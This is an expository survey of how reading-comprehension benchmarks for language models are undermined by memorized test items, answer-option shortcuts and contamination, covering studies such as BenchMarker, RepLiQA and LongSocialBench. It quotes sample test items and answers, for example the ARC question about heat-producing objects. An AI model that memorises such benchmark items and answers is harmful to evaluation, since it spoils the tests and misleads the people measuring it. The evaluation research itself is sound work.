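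Models can recall test questions as well as facts. Benchmarks are public, and a model that has seen a question with its answer can repeat the answer without understanding either. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for questions that appear online with their answers. Its toolkit searches the web for each question and its answer, and a language model judges whether the results contain the test item. The toolkit found 47% of TruthfulQA online, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and models scored higher on the items it found. The true share is probably larger, because the toolkit missed many items that people found with ordinary search engines. The audit gives no figure for SQuAD or its successors, because its benchmarks mostly test general knowledge, mathematics and common sense.

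A benchmark's training questions can also leak answers, as happened in the trial version of MuSiQue, where training and test questions overlapped. Language models widen the problem because they train on an enormous amount of text that nobody has separated from the tests.

### Passages that have changed since training

Wikipedia changes constantly, and a model has seen some versions of an article and not others. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, used this to test whether familiarity with a passage helps a model answer questions about it. They tested eight models with public training data on six benchmarks, including SQuAD, BoolQ and HotpotQA:

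1. Take edited versions of each passage from Wikipedia's revision history, and keep those that still contain the answer.
2. Drop any question that the model answers correctly with no passage.
3. Measure how close in meaning each edited passage is to the same article in the model's training text, on a scale up to 1.
4. Group the passages into ten bands by similarity and compute the model's accuracy in each band.

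Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training version. The fitted lines had an average slope of 66, so accuracy fell by about 6.6 points on average for each 0.1 drop in similarity. The slope ranged from 84 on SQuAD 2.0 to 24 on HotpotQA. On the four benchmarks where people also answered questions about the same passages, their accuracy did not fall consistently, so the edits had not simply made the questions unanswerable.

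The most striking result is on BoolQ, where the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model fell from 71.1% in the most similar band to 12.5% in one of the least similar. Random guessing on yes/no questions would score about 50%, but step 2 removes every question the model guessed correctly without the passage. On the remaining questions, a model that ignored the passage and repeated its guess would score close to zero. The 12.5% is therefore what one would expect from a model that mostly disregarded unfamiliar passages, and the 71.1% means that a familiar passage usually changed the model's answer. Because 12.5% is exactly one in eight, the lower band may have contained very few passages.

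Since step 2 removes the answers that a model can recall from the question alone, memory must help in some less direct way. A passage close to one the model has seen may help it recall a fact that it could not recall from the question alone, or familiar text may be easier to process. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Passages in the lowest bands may also be unusual in other ways, for example because someone rewrote the article completely. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

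### When the passage and the model disagree

If a passage agrees with what a model already believes, a correct answer could come from either the passage or the model's prior beliefs. The two sources lead to different answers when the passage states something false. *MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,103 multiple-choice questions from 13 kinds of reading task. One kind consists of questions about entities from SQuAD, and another consists of questions on passages that contradict common knowledge.

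| Model | SQuAD entity questions | Passages that contradict common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.9 | 9.0 |

Models in this table with higher scores on SQuAD's questions had lower scores on the contradictory passages. GPT-4o scored 12.0% on those passages, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was choosing the answers it had learned. Ma and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on memory instead of understanding the text.

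The models' instructions make that conclusion less secure. The models were told to read the passage and choose the most appropriate option, but not whether to follow the passage if it was wrong. A person who knew the fact might also have chosen the true answer. Ma and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of three small models got wrong, so every score in the table is lower than it would be on a random sample. Even so, the contrast shows that large models could get high scores on SQuAD either by understanding its passages or by remembering the facts in them.

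Another approach is to build a model that has memorized few facts. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184" and trained small models from scratch. Hermann's team had done this to the CNN/Daily Mail questions, and the new work extended it to everything the model reads. The models lost almost all their closed-book knowledge, although the program that finds names had missed 10% to 13% of them. When given the passage, they did better than ordinary models of the same size and training. On SQuAD, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7%, compared with 49.8% for its ordinary counterpart.

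Cohen and colleagues attribute the gain to a greater reliance on the supplied text, but the placeholders may also have contributed by making a shortcut easier. Each placeholder shows the type of thing it replaces, so for a "who" question every person in the passage is already labelled, which supplies half of the context/type heuristic. Even the best of these models scored only 59.8% on SQuAD, far below the systems of 2018, so the experiment is weak evidence about how strong models read.

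### Invented documents

Monteiro and colleagues had people invent documents to keep models from answering from memory. Their dataset, RepLiQA, has 89,770 questions on 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each, covering topics such as local news, company policies and regional folklore. A contractor in India hired 80 to 90 writers to make up the events, people and places, using tools such as random name generators. In one document, a ransomware attack hits Greenfield University on October 15, 2023.

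As with NewsQA, the question writers saw only a summary of each document, here an automatically generated one. As a result, about 20% of the questions have no answer in the document. A third group wrote the answers from the full text and copied the paragraph that supported each one.

The table compares RepLiQA with TriviaQA, whose facts are public. The scores are recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

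| Model | TriviaQA, with documents | TriviaQA, without | RepLiQA, with documents | RepLiQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| Mistral Small | 84.3 | 80.9 | 64.4 | 23.2 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |

Removing the documents barely changed most models' scores on TriviaQA, but it lowered GPT-4o's score on RepLiQA by 52 points. Scores on RepLiQA without documents are above zero because recall rewards long answers, which are likely to include some of the right words. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest score without documents, but only 8% of the words it wrote were in the reference answers. When asked what act the winner of an award for pogo-stick jumps performed, it earned a high score by repeating "pogo-stick" from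 the question. A few questions can also be answered from general knowledge, such as what a banshee is an omen of (death).

Monteiro and colleagues also note that models given the documents still score lower on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA, and take this as evidence that models rely more on memory than on the supplied text. This argument is weaker because the two datasets have different kinds of answers. Most TriviaQA answers are short names, while RepLiQA's annotators could add details to theirs, and a model that omits those details loses recall even if it read the document perfectly.

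They also found that larger models were not consistently better on the invented documents, and that the comparison could depend on how the answers were scored. Command R Plus had lower recall than the smaller Command R (46.4 against 50.2), but its answers were shorter and more precise, which put it slightly ahead on F1 (48.8 against 47.2), a score that penalises extra words. GPT-4o had the highest F1 of all 18 models, 61.9, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had one of the lowest, 33.3.

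Invented documents are unfamiliar to a model only if it hasn't trained on them. Monteiro and colleagues therefore divided RepLiQA into five parts and released them between June 2024 and June 2025. All five have now been public for more than a year, so a recent model may have trained on them, and a high score is weaker evidence that it read the passage.

### Removing questions that models already know

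Each RepLiQA document took an hour or more of paid work. A cheaper method is to start with existing questions and discard those that models can answer without the text. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (2025) does this for 12 datasets, including HotpotQA, MuSiQue and Natural Questions, on the reasoning that any right answer to the remaining questions must come from the text.

In *Inferential Question Answering* (2026), Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues filtered trivia questions with six models of one to eight billion parameters, keeping a question for testing only if all six failed it. They started this step with 17,203 questions, and their figures imply that about 3,100 remained. If so, at least one small model could already answer roughly four in five of the questions. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, uses a looser rule, discarding a question if at least two of three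 models commit to the right answer without the file. Its final set has 1,414 of the original 1,604 questions.

Any filter that keeps only the questions models fail will keep questions that are badly written or about obscure facts, along with those that require reading, much as in Sugawara's hard subsets. Closed-book scores on the filtered set are also low by construction, and the RECON paper warns that they are not an independent baseline. Nor does filtering protect against stronger models, since a model much larger than those Mozafari and colleagues used will probably know many of the answers those models missed.

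Recent events are another source of unfamiliar questions. *OKBench* (2025) automatically generates multiple-choice questions about them. Its annotators chose the right answer 10% of the time before reading the article and every time afterwards, which shows that the questions need the text and that the text is enough to answer them. These questions, like RepLiQA's, lose their value as newer models train on the news.

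### Answering from the options

Even when a multiple-choice test uses new documents, a model can sometimes answer without reading them, because the right answer is always among the options. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) reports that systems without the passage can do reasonably well, partly because they can rule out some options from the question alone. It proposes measures of how confidently a model answers without the passage, so that test designers can find questions that don't require reading it.

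Often a model doesn't need the question either. *Possible Stories* (2022) found words in the answer options of CosmosQA, a test of common-sense reading, that go with right or wrong answers more often than chance would predict. There were 421 such words by a looser statistical test and 84 by a stricter one. They included "enjoy" and "life", and the stock phrase for "none of the above" was also a strong indicator.

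The Possible Stories dataset reduces clues in the answer options by asking several questions about the same story with the same set of options. An option that is right for one question is wrong for another, so its wording reveals little about whether it is correct. Models that saw only the options scored lower on this dataset than on CosmosQA, RACE and another reading test. Models that saw the question and options but not the passage still did relatively well, because the design doesn't stop them from using common sense to match the question to an option.

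A model trained on a dataset can learn its quirks from thousands of examples. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* tested commercial language models without such training on five multiple-choice reading benchmarks, giving them only the answer options and neither the passage nor the question. The models beat the majority baseline on all five. They cannot have learned which words go with right answers from a benchmark's own training set, unless that set was in the text they were trained on.

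The same study then asked the models either to eliminate the options one at a time or to imagine a passage that would make an option correct. Both procedures scored about as well as answering directly from the options. The study takes this as a sign that the models' success comes from genuine reasoning and not only from quirks of the data. Similar scores don't establish this, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways. A model might also pick an option because of its wording and then invent a passage to fit it.

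### Whether guessing from options is a flaw

One side of the debate treats success with the options alone as a fault in the measurement, because a model that can do well without the question has not shown that it understood the question. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* calls this problem choice sensitivity, meaning that the options influence a model's decision more than understanding of the question does. It proposes a new score meant to isolate how much the question contributes.

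Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) that answering correctly from the options alone is not always a flaw. Rudinger and Srikanth had earlier made a similar point about inference models. The 2025 study gave 12 language models 1,000 questions from each of three tests: ARC, MMLU (college subjects) and a graduate-level test. The models saw either the full question or only the options, and answered with or without writing out their reasoning first.

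All 12 models beat random guessing when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Writing out reasoning helped significantly in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they did not. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only accuracy slightly.

To see how the models did it, one researcher read 180 reasoning traces on ARC questions, half from right answers and half from wrong ones. A second checked 20 of them and agreed on 93% of the labels. The models used five strategies:

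- recalling facts about the options
- eliminating options that are false in themselves, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass
- noticing what the options have in common, for example that three of them are non-renewable resources
- guessing the missing question and answering it
- using a superficial cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it looks like the "messiest" number

Only the last strategy is a damaging shortcut. The others use knowledge and reasoning that the tests were meant to measure, and superficial cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model guessed the missing question, its guess had the same meaning as the original in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it answered incorrectly.

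This is good evidence that the models reached some of their answers by guessing the question, provided that the traces describe what the models did. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces as soft evidence. The traces passed three checks, including one in which GPT-5 predicted a model's answer from its trace more than 90% of the time. That shows that the traces fit the answers, but a model could also write a good justification for an answer it had reached in another way. The guesses could also come from memory, since a model that had seen an ARC question in training could "infer" it from its options very well. None of the guesses reproduced a question word for word, but the researchers say they cannot rule out that the questions were in the training data.

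The defence is also weaker for reading tests. ARC and MMLU mostly test knowledge, so a model that works out the question from the options and answers it correctly has shown the knowledge being tested. A reading test is meant to show that the model can get information from a passage, and a model that guesses the question, imagines the passage and answers correctly has reasoned well without reading anything. The students in Powers and Wilson's SAT study did much the same. That might be acceptable in a college entrance exam, which can also reward verbal reasoning, but not in a benchmark that claims to measure reading comprehension.

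### Separating shortcuts from good guesses

The BenchMarker toolkit separates shortcuts from cases where a model works out the question from the options. Three strong models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question, and the toolkit takes a majority vote. It marks a question as having a shortcut if the models choose the right option but guess the wrong question. Given the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and soda can, a model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It might instead reason that the other three are hard to recycle and that the question must be about recycling, which the toolkit would not mark as a shortcut.

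In the audit, 21% of the questions in one benchmark had shortcuts by this rule. Part of that figure must be luck, since the rule cannot tell a superficial cue from a lucky guess. Suppose that three models choose blindly and independently among four options and never guess the question. The chance that at least two of them are right is

- 3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64, or about 16%

If the three models always made the same guess, the rate expected by chance would be 25%. A rate of 21% is therefore hard to distinguish from chance without knowing how often the models agree when they are wrong. Judging whether two questions match also adds error. GPT-5, the best judge, agreed with human labels 82% of the time, compared with 64% for labelling every question as sound.

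Reading a model's reasoning traces may be more useful for fixing individual questions. An ARC question asks which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. The original question broke an old rule of test writing, that all the options should be of the same kind.

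Larger repairs to a benchmark can create new flaws. MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU, added wrong options written by a language model. This lowered scores, as intended, but the BenchMarker audit found that it also introduced implausible options and questions with more than one right answer. A lower score after such a change does not by itself show that the test is better.

### How one recent benchmark checks itself

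Designers now often build these checks into new benchmarks. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) has 1,462 four-option questions on 94 complete online discussions from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, typically about 73,000 tokens long. One question is about a comment that proposes crowdfunding a billboard near Apple's headquarters to criticise a redesign. It asks how many of the ten replies support the idea, object to it or change the subject. The options are four similar sets of numbers, such as five, three and two.

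The writing rules are meant to prevent the shortcuts that worked on earlier benchmarks. Writers had to give the options parallel phrasing and could not use the evidence's distinctive words in the question. Each wrong option had to reflect a plausible misreading, such as counting replies in the wrong part of the thread. Writers also searched the web for each question's key phrases, and rewrote or dropped any question they could answer without the discussion.

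Liu and colleagues then tested 18 models with parts of the input missing or scrambled. The last column subtracts the 25% expected from guessing.

| Input | Average accuracy | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 31.5 | 6.5 |
| Title and first post only | 35.4 | 10.4 |
| Question only | 38.0 | 13.0 |
| Whole discussion, comments in shuffled order | 40.4 | 15.4 |
| Whole discussion | 43.9 | 18.9 |
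| Whole discussion, relevant part identified | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| People, whole discussion | 72.4 | 47.4 |

Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that options, question wording and topic are not enough to solve the benchmark. But the average model given only the question still earned about 69% of the above-chance points it earned with the whole discussion, and it earned 81% with the comments in random order. The 73,000 tokens of text therefore added little to the typical model's score.

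This result reflects the models more than the questions. Several of the 18 models are weak. Llama 3.2 90B scored 35.6% with the full discussion, less than the average question-only score. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest, scored 56.0%, and 63.0% when the prompt told it to eliminate wrong options first. Partial-input scores for each model would show whether the strong ones gained much more from reading. The comparison is also approximate, because Liu and colleagues ran the partial-input tests on samples of the questions and the full test on all of them.

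Liu and colleagues say the question-only test gave the model nothing but the question. However, a model that could not see the answer options could do no better than chance at naming the right letter, unless some letters were right more often than others. The model presumably saw the options too, in which case the 38.0% measures what a model can do without the discussion, as in the school tests without passages.

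Another test took away the options instead. The models saw the discussion and the question and wrote a short answer, which counted as right if its content matched the correct option. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on the same questions. If models either knew the answer or guessed blindly, the fall should have been much larger. Let k be the share of questions to which the average model knows the answer. Then

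- 43.9% = k + 0.25 × (1 − k), so k = 25.2%

and removing the options should have cost nearly 19 points. Two things could explain the smaller loss. Wrong options written to look plausible may draw a model away from the right answer, so that a model without the knowledge does worse than a blind guesser. Many answers are also small numbers, which a model can guess without seeing them listed.

The ranking of the 18 models did not change (rank correlation 1.00). This is surprising, because some neighbouring models are only 0.1 or 0.2 points apart on the full benchmark. If the result holds, the multiple-choice format inflates the scores without affecting the ranking. It is still unclear whether the ranking reflects reading, since all the models may benefit about equally from the same cues.

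Memorization seems to matter little here. Liu and colleagues tested models on Stack Exchange discussions from 2008 to 2018, which the models had probably seen in training, and on Hacker News discussions from early 2026, which they mostly could not have seen. The average scores were 43.6% and 44.9%, respectively. The comparison would miss a modest effect, because Stack Exchange threads are shallow and Hacker News threads have long chains of replies.

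The human score of 72.4% comes from five graduate students who each answered 150 questions with the full discussion and the four options. Nobody tested them without the discussion. College students who took SAT reading questions without the passages also beat chance, so some of the models' 38.0% may come from informed guessing that people could do too.
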